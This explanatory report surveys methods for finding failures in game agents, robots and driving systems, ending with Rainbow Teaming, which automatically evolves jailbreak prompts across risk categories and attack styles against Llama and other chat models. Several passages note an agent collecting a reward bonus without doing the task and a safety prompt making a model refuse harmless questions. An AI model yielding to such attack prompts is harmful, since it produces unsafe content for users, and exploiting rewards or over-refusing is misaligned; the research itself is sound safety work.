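RAID is less useful for confirming that a fix has worked. Two runs with different random starts found overlapping but different sets of strategies, so an exploit can be missing from a run after the fix just because the search didn't find it. A tester still has to try the old shot by hand.

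### What the reviewer has to decide

Marple gives a developer a sentence to read, the curious agents leave a path on a map, and RAID produces short clips of goals. A person can review each of these quickly. The map faults are also easy to judge, because the designers had already decided that players shouldn't fly out of the arena and just hadn't noticed that they could.

Software can sometimes make this kind of comparison too. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), an agent plays through quests and reports anything that looks wrong. A judge model then checks each report against the game's source code and a list of planted bugs. It can credit the agent for finding a real bug that isn't on the list. Reports it can't settle remain inconclusive.

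The hockey shots are harder to judge. RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a shot the designers meant to reward, and reading the source code may not be enough to distinguish them either. If a shot scores nine times in ten, the goalie could be flawed, or the high success rate could be a fair reward for a difficult move. Two designers could watch the same clip and disagree.

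## ReQueST: asking people to judge imagined behavior before deployment

Game testers can safely let an agent beat the goalie thousands of times, but letting a car or a household robot show its worst behavior could hurt someone, and often nobody has built an accurate simulator of the place where it will work. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a simulator from recorded experience and using it to show people behavior that no agent has carried out. They called the method ReQueST, for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

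People's labels train a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate each situation, and the deployed agent acts on those predictions. ReQueST uses four criteria to pick clips for people to label. One is novelty, so its experiments can compare novelty with the other criteria.

### From recordings to a deployed agent

1. Record an agent acting in the environment, and train a model on the recordings. The model predicts which starting states are likely and what follows each action.
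2. Use this model to generate a few imagined trajectories, and have a rater label every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train the reward model on all the labels so far. It consists of four networks that start from different random weights and each predict the label.
4. Return to step 2 until the rater is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.
5. Deploy an agent that plans ahead with the environment model and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

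The repeated rounds also let the rater review behavior before any real car moves. For example, the rater might see that the highest-scoring imagined trajectories show a car cutting across the grass.

Ideally, step 2 would show the rater whichever trajectory would improve the deployed agent most once labeled. Nobody can calculate this, because it means averaging over all possible trajectories and knowing where the agent will work. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler measures of usefulness, and each round produces one trajectory for each:

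- Uncertainty is the amount by which the four networks disagree about the labels.
- High predicted reward finds behavior the agent would choose if it were deployed now. If the clip shows something bad, the rater has caught a mistake the agent would have exploited.
- Low predicted reward adds examples of unsafe states, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
- Novelty is the distance from the trajectories already labeled, whatever their predicted reward.

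The program then looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here J is one of the four measures, p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one clip has a usefulness (J) of 5 and a log-likelihood of −40, while another has 3 and −10. The first clip scores higher when λ = 0 (5 against 3), but the second scores higher when λ = 0.1 (2 against 1).

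The likelihood covers the starting state and the consequences of each action, but has no term for the action itself. A car can therefore count as perfectly realistic if it swerves off the road for no reason, but not if it jumps across the map.

### A trap that training never reached

In the simplest driving-like task, the agent is a point that moves around a square with a goal toward the lower left and a trap toward the upper right. During training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, so it rarely gets near the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to go around the trap to reach the goal.

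The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations of an agent traveling to the goal. These contained neutral states along the way and good ones farther up and to the right, so the model extrapolated that going even farther in that direction was good too. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner, past the goal. These were labeled neutral, which corrected the mistake. Later, the high-reward queries were inside the goal and the low-reward ones inside the trap. The uncertain ones were along the edges of both regions, and the novel ones were in the corners of the map.

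The finished reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that collected labels by acting in the training environment, one at random and one by maximizing the current predicted reward. Neither baseline learned to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

This win is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers deliberately put the trap where the baselines would rarely go, and they call the setup a sanity check. They also wrote the environment model for this task by hand, and a query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one jump. Simulated users that knew where the trap was provided all the labels.

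When the researchers tested the agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, or did worse. The same happened in a second task, recognizing handwritten digits. When test conditions match those in the recorded data, real experience is better training data than invented experience. But in the third task, a car racing video game, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same, mostly because the baselines seldom left the road and so collected few unsafe examples.

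Much of the advantage in navigation also comes from being able to ask about places the agent has never been. Another baseline could do this too, because it drew positions at random from the whole map. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline in navigation and on the digits, and clearly beat it in car racing. Choosing the queries carefully therefore helps, but much less than a gap of 100 percent to zero would imply.

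### What the novelty queries contributed

To find out which queries mattered, Reddy and colleagues removed one type at a time and ran the experiments again.

In the digit task, the training environment contained only the numerals 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, so imagined images could supply the numerals missing from training. Removing the novelty queries made the classifier worse at first. Later in training it made the classifier better, because the queries had become repetitive. They were far from the earlier images by the distance measure, but they looked like grainy versions of the same few digits.

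In navigation, removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance, but removing the novelty queries did not. In car racing, removing the low-reward queries, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, hurt performance most. The novelty queries showed the car standing still. The recordings mostly showed cars in motion, so a stationary car was about as different from them as a realistic clip could be.

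ReQueST's novelty measure may have added to the repetition. It averages over everything labeled so far, while novelty search averages over only the k nearest neighbors. Suppose 95 labeled clips show a moving car and five show a parked one. A sixth clip of a parked car resembles only 5 percent of the labeled clips, so ReQueST would still score it as very novel. Novelty search with k = 5 would give it a score of about zero.

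Even a better-calculated distance would only measure how much a clip differs from earlier ones, and a label is informative when it was hard to predict. Suppose a delivery robot's reward model has just two networks. If the robot is parked in an empty basement, both networks may give "neutral" a probability of 99 percent, even if no earlier clip showed a basement. Their disagreement, by ReQueST's formula, is then zero. If the robot squeezes past someone on crutches, in a corridor that may look almost the same as in a hundred earlier clips, one network may put the chance of "unsafe" at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. The disagreement is then 0.37, and the rater's answer will show that at least one network was badly wrong.

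Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. A rater who wants to minimize deaths and a rater who refuses to actively cause harm will agree in nearly all everyday cases, such as when the other track is empty. Their answers differ only when there are people on both tracks and more on the current one, so it takes a case like this to learn which view a rater holds.

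Novelty is still useful because disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share. Such errors are especially likely early in training, when the reward model has little data. Safety reviewers worry about these errors most because nothing in the model's output shows that they are there.

The experiment also measured how well the reward model performed after training, which isn't what a reviewer wants to know. Its user was simulated and couldn't be surprised. A clip of a car stopped in the middle of the road may teach the reward model little, but a person who had never thought about stopped cars might be glad to see it once, though probably not twenty times. Removing one type of query also shows only what that type adds to the others, so it may understate what novelty queries would achieve alone.

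### Realistic or informative

The best value of λ differed between tasks. An intermediate value worked best on the digits. Navigation needed λ = 0, since a realistic path from the training start would hardly ever have reached the trap. Car racing worked best at the other extreme, λ = ∞, where every frame must follow from the previous one according to the environment model.

People have to understand a clip before they can label it. In car racing, the basic method produced incomprehensible videos even when λ was high, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real frame and restrict how the later frames could change. When they set λ to 0, the novelty queries stopped showing a parked car and showed the edge of the map instead, where the game draws only a white void and a rater can't sensibly say whether it is safe to drive.

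A high λ keeps clips realistic and easy to judge, but it can also remove the rare events that reviewers most need to see. An environment model gives a low likelihood to impossible events, and it may do the same to real events that are missing from its recordings. If nobody recorded a car on ice, a high λ will tend to remove skids along with cars that pass through walls.

### Trying it with real people

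In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena, which it saw from a first-person view. Two apples lay in the open and a third was behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena and trying not to fall, for a total of 160 person-hours. The researchers trained the environment model on the resulting 15,000 recordings. They then generated 500 imagined clips from random actions and asked a contractor to draw a curve under each one, showing moment by moment how well the agent was doing. Annotating these clips took 8 person-hours. Annotating another 200, half optimized for high predicted reward and half for low, took 2 person-hours.

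The hours in the table don't quite match its figure of about 90 seconds per sketch. Making 500 sketches in 8 hours is 58 seconds each, and 200 in 2 hours is 36 seconds each. At 90 seconds each, the 700 sketches would have taken 17.5 hours instead of 10. Either way, recording the experience took far more time than judging the clips.

In the arena without walls, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. However, the standard agent became better at the task, eating all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

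A second version of the arena contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that produced a competent agent there, although its agent still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in small arenas where they were hard to avoid.

These results support learning from imagined clips, but they provide little evidence about searching for variety, because Rahtz and colleagues didn't use novelty or uncertainty to choose clips. With random actions, only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple.

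The contractors were also applying judgments the researchers had already made. Their instructions specified the height of the curve at each distance from an apple, and the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got close to the edge or a block. If a clip was too blurry to follow, they had to score it as zero, the same as an uneventful one. People working from such a rubric can label a great deal of behavior, but they have little room to object to something its writers never considered. The contractors may also have been less inclined to object because the work was unpleasant. The researchers describe it as extremely monotonous, and during one round contractors reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged.

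Rahtz and colleagues found that their learned simulator wasn't good enough for someone to watch the finished agent in it and decide whether to release it. The simulator didn't stay coherent for a whole episode of about 15 seconds, and apples would appear and disappear. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the real arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be an option in a real-world task. The imagined clips also didn't test the whole reward. The query search left out a hand-written bonus the researchers had added for eating apples, and the deployed agent found a way to collect it without eating any.

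### Who should choose the clips?

Later projects have tried to learn more from each minute of a rater's time. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that labeling every step is too much work, and ask people which of two imagined trajectories they prefer. Their system first builds a varied pool from the plans it considered before its final choice, including poor ones. It then picks the pairs that should reveal most about the rater's preferences. This seems a sensible response to the problem of the parked car, because a trajectory has to be informative as well as different before a person is asked to judge it.

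In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person produces the clips by driving a car inside the learned simulator and deliberately getting into trouble. The researchers then cut the recordings into clips for labeling. Ten drives of 30 seconds each were enough. ReQueST, by comparison, needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip. For its best model, this added four hours of waiting to about an hour and 40 minutes of labeling.

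With the same kind of labels, the agent trained on human driving scored higher than the ReQueST agent, although the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06). The two agents spent similar amounts of time on the grass. The human clips also had a higher diversity score than the ReQueST clips (25.64 against 14.38). However, this score measures how much the states vary within each clip, so a clip of a parked car scores low even if parking is unusual behavior.

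A map of all the states gives a better idea of coverage. The human clips spread more widely, but ReQueST reached a few regions that the human driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritize. That may be true for learning to drive well, but a safety reviewer might want to look at those regions, because people can steer only toward trouble they have thought of or happen to run into. The researchers also suggest having a person drive first, then running a few rounds of optimization to find what the person left out.

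The same project provides rare data on how well people agree about imagined clips. Two raters went through 600 pairs, saying whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which they preferred. Both raters skipped 172 pairs (29 percent), for reasons such as garbled simulator output or ambiguity. When both raters answered, they disagreed on 2 percent of the pairs where at least one clip showed something unsafe and 23 percent of the pairs where both clips were safe.

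The 2 percent figure is encouraging, but it excludes the skipped pairs. In many of the cases that divided the raters, the car veered toward the grass and quickly recovered, or drove very close to the edge. Skipping these cases is reasonable for training a reward model on clean labels. But ambiguous cases may be the most valuable ones for a reviewer, because they show that nobody has yet decided where the limit is.

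### Could it really happen?

A person watching an imagined clip has to judge both whether the behavior is acceptable and whether it could happen at all. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows how mixing up these judgments can reward an agent for exploiting a faulty environment model. If the model lets the agent pass through a maze wall, for example, a rater who has to pick the better of two routes may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter.

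They propose asking people which of two clips is more realistic and using the answers to repair the environment model. In a test on 10-by-10 mazes, they directed 1,600 such comparisons at places where the model was uncertain. The share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 88 to 97 percent, compared with 93 percent when they spread the comparisons evenly. A program with access to the true rules gave the answers, so the test doesn't show how well people would do.

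Video models now produce imagined clips far more convincing than the blurry apples of 2022. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) run robot policies inside a video model and have a judge model score the results. The scores correlate almost perfectly with evaluations of real robots (r = 0.989). But this mainly shows that the method can rank policies by overall performance, since errors in individual clips can cancel out in an average. A reviewer looking for one dangerous act needs the individual clip to be accurate.

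*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this, using a reward model that had to pick the best of five short action sequences for a robot arm. The model succeeded 30 percent of the time when it saw only the starting image, the instruction and the planned actions. Adding an imagined video of the outcome raised this to 33 percent, while adding a recording of the actual outcome instead raised it to 51 percent. An imagined video can show a successful grasp where the real robot would have had an unstable grip or a collision. People may be better than this model at spotting such errors, but they can't see a collision that the video leaves out.

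A fairly simple way to check the clips that do look dangerous is to restage them with a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed robot policy from Google DeepMind in a video model, using pictures of a tabletop with hazards edited in. When told to grab a red block quickly, the imagined robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then restaged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

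A language model had filtered the scenes so that each contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, which made the search much narrower than a search for anything new. The clips lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere. Restaging a scene can expose a false alarm caused by such an error, but it can't reveal a failure that the video model didn't generate.

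## Searching for situations in which robots and game-playing agents fail

The tabletop tests of Google DeepMind's robot kept the policy fixed and changed the scene. Quality-diversity search can automate this kind of test and vary both the scene and the actions of any people in it.

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, illustrates the idea with a robot that helps someone steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. The robot works well throughout a user study. Then a family uses it in a kitchen where the stove is far from the sink, and one day somebody forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks it up, stretches toward the stove, reaches the limit of what its motors can hold, and drops the boiling water. Long reaches and forgotten steps are both ordinary, but a tester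 would have to think of combining them to test for this failure.

A scenario is a list of numbers that specifies the surroundings and how everyone except the robot under test behaves. In the kitchen, it would include the positions of the pot and the stove and the settings of a simulated person. The descriptor might be the distance from pot to stove and how rationally the person acts. MAP-Elites again keeps the highest-scoring scenario in each cell, here the one where the task goes worst.

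### A robot arm and two bottles

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of two bottles. The robot has to infer which bottle the person wants and helps by moving toward the more likely one. Its algorithm was already widely used, and the researchers had found it reliable.

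Nine numbers define each scenario. Four set the positions of the bottles within an area of 25 by 20 centimeters. The other five shift the simulated person's path sideways at five points, by up to 5 centimeters each. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The grid divides the distance between the bottles into 25 intervals and the deviation of the person's path from a straight line into 100, which gives 2,500 cells.

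The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that searched only for the slowest scenarios. Each run simulated 10,000 scenarios. The average time in the last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Search | Coverage | QD-score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
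| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

CMA-ES found slightly worse cases on average but covered the smallest part of the grid. The gap in coverage grew when the researchers replaced the path axis with an estimate of how rational the person was. MAP-Elites filled 62.8 percent of that grid, compared with 24.8 percent for CMA-ES and 22.3 percent for random search.

Random search does poorly because drawing the nine numbers evenly doesn't spread the scenarios evenly over the grid. A person steers almost perfectly only if all five sideways shifts are small. The chance that all five are under 1 centimeter is (1/5)⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, so a whole run of random search would try about three scenarios with such a person. Once MAP-Elites has found one of these scenarios, it can make many small changes to it.

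Unsurprisingly, the robot often went to the wrong bottle when the person steered erratically. But the arm also ran out of time in some cells where the person steered almost perfectly. The researchers replayed one of these scenarios and saw that one bottle stood directly behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, the arm came close to the near one and stopped there.

The researchers traced the failure to the robot's code. The algorithm assigns each bottle a cost, which drops once the gripper gets close, and it treats a bottle with a lower cost as more likely to be the person's goal. Passing the near bottle was enough for the algorithm to strongly favor the wrong one. The simulated person pushed the joystick more gently as the gripper approached the next point on the path, so the robot's movement canceled the push. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the arm reached the right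 bottle. A real user could also have freed the arm, but only by pushing the joystick as hard as possible against the robot's movement.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced several of the generated scenarios with a real arm and joystick, which helps rule out a quirk of the simulator.

Neither axis of the grid measured whether the bottles were in line. The search kept the scenario because it was the slowest in its cell, and people noticed the alignment only when they watched the replay. The researchers suggest making alignment a new axis and searching again. This is a sensible way to use an archive because nobody has to choose the right descriptor at the start.

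### Predicting results to save simulations

A run of 10,000 bottle scenarios took about 20 minutes on a large computer, because none lasted more than 10 seconds. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) studies a longer task, in which a person labels three packages while a robot stamps them. One simulation takes a couple of minutes, so the team trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out.

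1. Run a quality-diversity search that uses the network's predictions in place of simulations, and collect the results in a temporary archive.
2. Take some scenarios from this archive and run them in the simulator, after moving any packages that overlap or lie outside the work area.
3. Add them to the final archive according to what actually happened, and retrain the network on the results.
4. Start a new temporary archive and return to step 1.

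If the network wrongly predicts a disaster, simulating the scenario reveals the mistake, and the network learns from it. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. Only 2 to 4 percent of scenarios landed in exactly the predicted cell, but the scenarios still spread widely over the grid. After 10,000 simulations, the better of the two versions had a QD-score of about 113,000, compared with 68,000 for MAP-Elites and 62,000 for random search. With a different pair of descriptors, neither version was significantly better than MAP-Elites. In the bottle task, making the predictions took more time than it saved.

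The team hadn't anticipated one simple failure, in which the person and the robot worked smoothly on separate packages until both needed the last one and one had to wait. The search also found bugs in the simulator. Small errors in the file describing the robot had kept the simulated arm from reaching some places that the real arm could reach, and the team corrected them.

With the stronger search, Bhatt and colleagues also found failures in the bottle task that MAP-Elites had missed. These failures occurred when the bottles were far apart and the person steered well, conditions in which the arm had looked efficient in the earlier archive. Each cell contains only the worst case found so far, so a cell showing good performance is evidence that the robot is safe there only if the search was thorough.

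### Football positions that TiZero plays badly

A robot should always be able to reach a bottle, so taking a long time to do so is a fair sign of a problem. But in a competitive game, an agent can lose because its position was hopeless. For example, conceding a goal isn't a mistake if the opponent already has the ball in front of an open goal.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, deal with this by scoring each position by regret, the difference between how well the agent does and how well it could have done. Their method, MADRID, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, then the best agent for a simulated game of 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days. Nobody knows the best possible way to play, so MADRID uses another policy as a reference:

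regret ≈ V(R, T) − V(T, T)

R is the reference policy and T is TiZero. V(R, T) is the result when R plays against TiZero from a given position. It is 1 if R scores, −1 if TiZero scores, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps (a full game has 3,000). V(T, T) is the result when TiZero replaces R and plays against a copy of itself. The researchers averaged over four repeats.

Suppose R scores in three of four repeats and nobody scores in the other, so V(R, T) = 0.75. From the same position, TiZero concedes once in four repeats and never scores, so V(T, T) = −0.25 and the regret is 1. In the open-goal position, both R and TiZero would concede every time, so the regret would be −1 − (−1) = 0 and there would be no reason to keep that position in the search.

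A perfect player would do at least as well as R, so without luck this estimate would be a lower bound on the true regret. But the search keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on four repeats, so the ones it keeps tend to be inflated by luck. The measure also misses any error that TiZero shares with every reference policy. Three of the 51 reference policies were the game's built-in bots, and the other 48 were earlier versions of TiZero saved during its training, which probably share many of its weaknesses.

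Each scenario consists of the starting positions of the ball and the 20 players who aren't goalkeepers. The grid divides the field into 160 zones for the ball's position. It has one cell for each combination of zone and reference policy, or 8,160 cells in total. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the references on average, with regret just below zero. In about 90 percent of the positions MADRID collected, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70 percent the reference scored against it. The contrast is partly due to MADRID's archive keeping only the worst positions. A fairer comparison is with a version of MADRID that kept the same kind of archive but drew every new position from scratch. That version nearly matched MADRID at first but fell behind later, so altering known bad positions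 helped.

The team then watched the highest-ranking positions and described 11 kinds of tactical error. TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside, shoots into its own goal when under no pressure, and tries to score from narrow angles when it could first move toward the center. Its players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one clip, an opponent moves slowly past three defenders and scores.

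The grid records where the ball is but not offside or sprinting, so people who knew football had to recognize these patterns. The reference policy made this easier because they could watch it play from the same position and see what TiZero should have done.

### Could the situation really occur?

MADRID starts by placing players on the field at random, and many of these positions might never occur in a match. High regret shows that a better player could have done better from a position, but not that the position is likely to occur. An own goal from a bizarre position may not matter much. The weakness against slow opponents is more worrying, because any opponent can choose to slow down. A reviewer therefore needs to work out what caused a failure and whether the same cause occurs in ordinary situations.

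The robot experiments also leave open whether real people would move in the ways that cause failures. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four failures with a real arm, but only while a person copied the simulated person's movements. They point out that a study in which people acted freely would need a very large number of participants to observe such rare failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a more targeted study, in which researchers arrange the objects as they were in a simulated failure and watch whether people behave as the simulation assumed.

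Limiting what the search can change can make scenarios more realistic. When Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the person's speed and rationality as well as the packages, they ruled out people who were unrealistically slow or irrational. The failures fell into broadly the same categories as before, which the team suspects was because of the limits. Limits that excluded all careless behavior would also exclude the person who forgets to empty the pot.

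Another way is to repair impossible scenes. After the search proposes positions for the packages, a program moves them by the smallest total amount that satisfies a list of rules, such as "no two packages overlap". The search can exploit this by placing packages far outside the work area, since the repair moves them to the edge of that area. The team discouraged this by lowering a scenario's score according to how much repair it needed. Repair makes a scene physically possible but not necessarily likely, and somebody has to write the rules.

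A generative model trained on human-made examples can learn what is typical without such rules. Nikolaidis describes using one to produce levels for a Mario game that look human-designed, although many of its raw levels were impossible to finish and needed repair. He expects that simulated people could be handled similarly, by searching over a learned summary of human strategies. Like ReQueST's realism setting, this approach can leave out the unusual cases a tester needs.

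Researchers who test self-driving cars need traffic scenarios that are both dangerous and realistic. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that models trained to imitate recorded traffic have trouble producing dangerous situations, because most of the recordings are uneventful. But optimizing the other cars to create danger may make them drive in ways no real person would. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that strict realism can weaken the test.

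Driving recordings can be uneventful. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that the recording car never moves in 20 percent of the clips in a large Waymo dataset, and that 30 percent of opening frames have no other road user within 10 meters. They trained a model to generate realistic traffic scenes, then trained it further to add one vehicle wherever that would lead the tested car to cause a crash, with a penalty for straying too far from realistic traffic. The method rejects scenes in which the added vehicle starts off the road, overlaps another vehicle, or hits the tested car within the first second. Across 12 combinations of driving policies, it substantially increased the number of crashes that were the tested car's fault.

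The software counts the tested car as at fault if its front hits something while the car is moving faster than 0.5 meters per second. A person might instead blame a driver who cut in just ahead. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a stricter test based on whether braking would have avoided the crash. In one group of avoidable scenarios, where another car brakes, the published driving systems Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner crashed in 58 percent and 15 percent of cases, respectively.

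These two projects look for failures without trying to fill a grid. *CaDRE* (2024), by contrast, used quality-diversity search for driving. It started from real recorded trajectories and altered them, to keep the results plausible. It covered three situations, including U-turns and high-speed lane changes. But it changed only one other vehicle at a time and ignored lanes and barriers, so the results could still be unrealistic.

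### Robots that follow written instructions

Some of the best recent evidence that variety helps find failures comes from tests on robot arms. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On ten standard tasks, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate, all three succeeded at least 96 percent of the time.

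The Q-DEG method varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, along with the color of the background and reflections. A repair step keeps the scene consistent with the instruction, so a bowl that should be next to the plate can't end up across the table. Each scene's score is the share of four attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail.

This exception serves a similar purpose to regret, because one success proves that the robot can do the task in that scene. The success also gives the team an example to use for training. But the exception penalizes scenes in which the robot always fails at something a person would find easy, and a safety reviewer might want to see those most. Such scenes can be common. When the researchers drew all 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges, the models failed so consistently that, out of 800 scenes per model, averages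 of only 0, 29 and 179 qualified.

The descriptor is also unusual because it comes from the model's internal activity at the start of an attempt, which the researchers compress to two numbers and place on a 100-by-100 grid. Two scenes count as different if the model processes them differently, so nobody has to guess in advance which differences matter. But the two numbers capture only about half of the variation, and they have no plain meaning like "distance between bottles". A reviewer would have to look at the scenes in each region to find out what they had in common.

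The team compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES and with random changes around the standard scenes. Each method had 3,200 attempts per model. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied, as measured by an image model that wasn't used in the search. For π₀.₅, the most robust of the three models, Q-DEG also found more qualifying scenes than CMA-ES, even though CMA-ES was again used to search only for failures. For the other two models, Q-DEG and CMA-ES found similar numbers.

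The researchers then trained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes. They tested it on the standard tasks and on held-out scenes from each of the three methods. The table shows the average success rate over these four test sets.

| Model | Original | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
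| π₀.₅ | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Training on Q-DEG scenes gave the best average for every model, but its lead over training on CMA-ES scenes ranged from 2 to 14 points. On the held-back Q-DEG scenes, π₀.₅ improved from 38 to 82 percent. The training also made all three models slightly worse at the standard tasks, with the largest drop for π₀-FAST, from 97 to 90 percent. π₀-FAST gained almost 20 points on the held-back random scenes, but less than 2 points on either the CMA-ES or the Q-DEG ones.

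Extra training on Q-DEG scenes also helped a real robot arm that had to move its gripper around the rim of a bowl. The arm reached the bowl more consistently, whereas without this training it often went to the same empty spot beside the bowl.

In the simulated tests, software counted an attempt as a failure if the robot did not complete its task. Missing the bowl therefore counts the same as knocking it onto the floor, and a robot that breaks a glass but finishes the task counts as a success. The search found new situations in which the robot failed by a standard people had already set. To find behavior that this standard doesn't cover, someone would also have to watch the successful attempts.

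## Rainbow Teaming: filling a grid of failures in language models

A search can vary a robot's surroundings by making small changes to a list of numbers. A language model's input is mostly text, and random changes to text tend to produce gibberish. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having one language model rewrite the prompts that another has to answer. Samvelyan was also the first author of the study that searched for TiZero's weaknesses, and Rainbow Teaming follows a similar plan, with prompts in place of football positions.

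The method automates red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developers can find and repair the fault.

### Rewriting prompts toward a chosen cell

One axis of the grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and for each cell the search looks for the prompt that draws the most harmful reply from the target model.

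1. Have a language model, called the mutator, write some starting prompts.
2. Pick a prompt at random from the archive, and pick a different cell as its destination, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
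5. Send the new prompt to the target and record the reply.
6. Show a judge model this reply and the reply to the prompt that now holds the cell, and ask which is more harmful. If the new reply is, the new prompt takes the cell.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Judge models can favor whichever answer they read first, so the program repeats the comparison with the order swapped and takes a majority vote.

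Unlike MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and files the prompt there regardless of what the mutator writes. This removes the need for a classifier and keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories. But the grid's labels then record what the mutator was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. If it was told to use an uncommon dialect but wrote plain English, the prompt still competes for the dialect cell.

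### Results on the models of 2024

After 2,000 iterations, about 92 percent of the prompts in the archive drew an unsafe reply from each of two Meta models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98 percent for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better than the small one, giving unsafe replies to 90 percent or more of the prompts. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and already had a successor when the paper came out, so these results are weak evidence of how easily today's models fail.

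The search processes prompts in batches of at least 16, so a run produces 32,000 or more candidates for 100 places.

To test whether rewriting prompts across cells helped, Samvelyan's team tried two simpler versions of the method. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both found fewer successful attacks. An approach that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes, so a successful prompt in one cell is a useful starting point for others. Rewriting across cells also helped when the team searched for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. Writing every question from scratch lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.79 and left a tenth of that grid empty, with short questions especially hard to find.

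Carrying ideas between cells can also fill the grid with near-copies. When the researchers removed the similarity check in step 4, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the overlap in the prompts' wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search was reusing a few very effective prompts and changing little more than the topic. The resulting archive is better by success rate alone, and it could help someone looking for a weakness that doesn't depend on the topic, but a reviewer who read all 100 entries would mostly be reading the same failure again.

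The results also depend on the target's system prompt. When the researchers gave Llama 2 an older prompt that stressed safety, the attack success rate fell to 51 percent, but the model also refused some harmless questions. A reviewer therefore needs an archive made with the prompt the deployed model will use.

### Checking the judges

All these success rates come from GPT-4, which labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The team also used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content. To check both, four of the researchers labeled 100 replies without knowing how the models had rated them.

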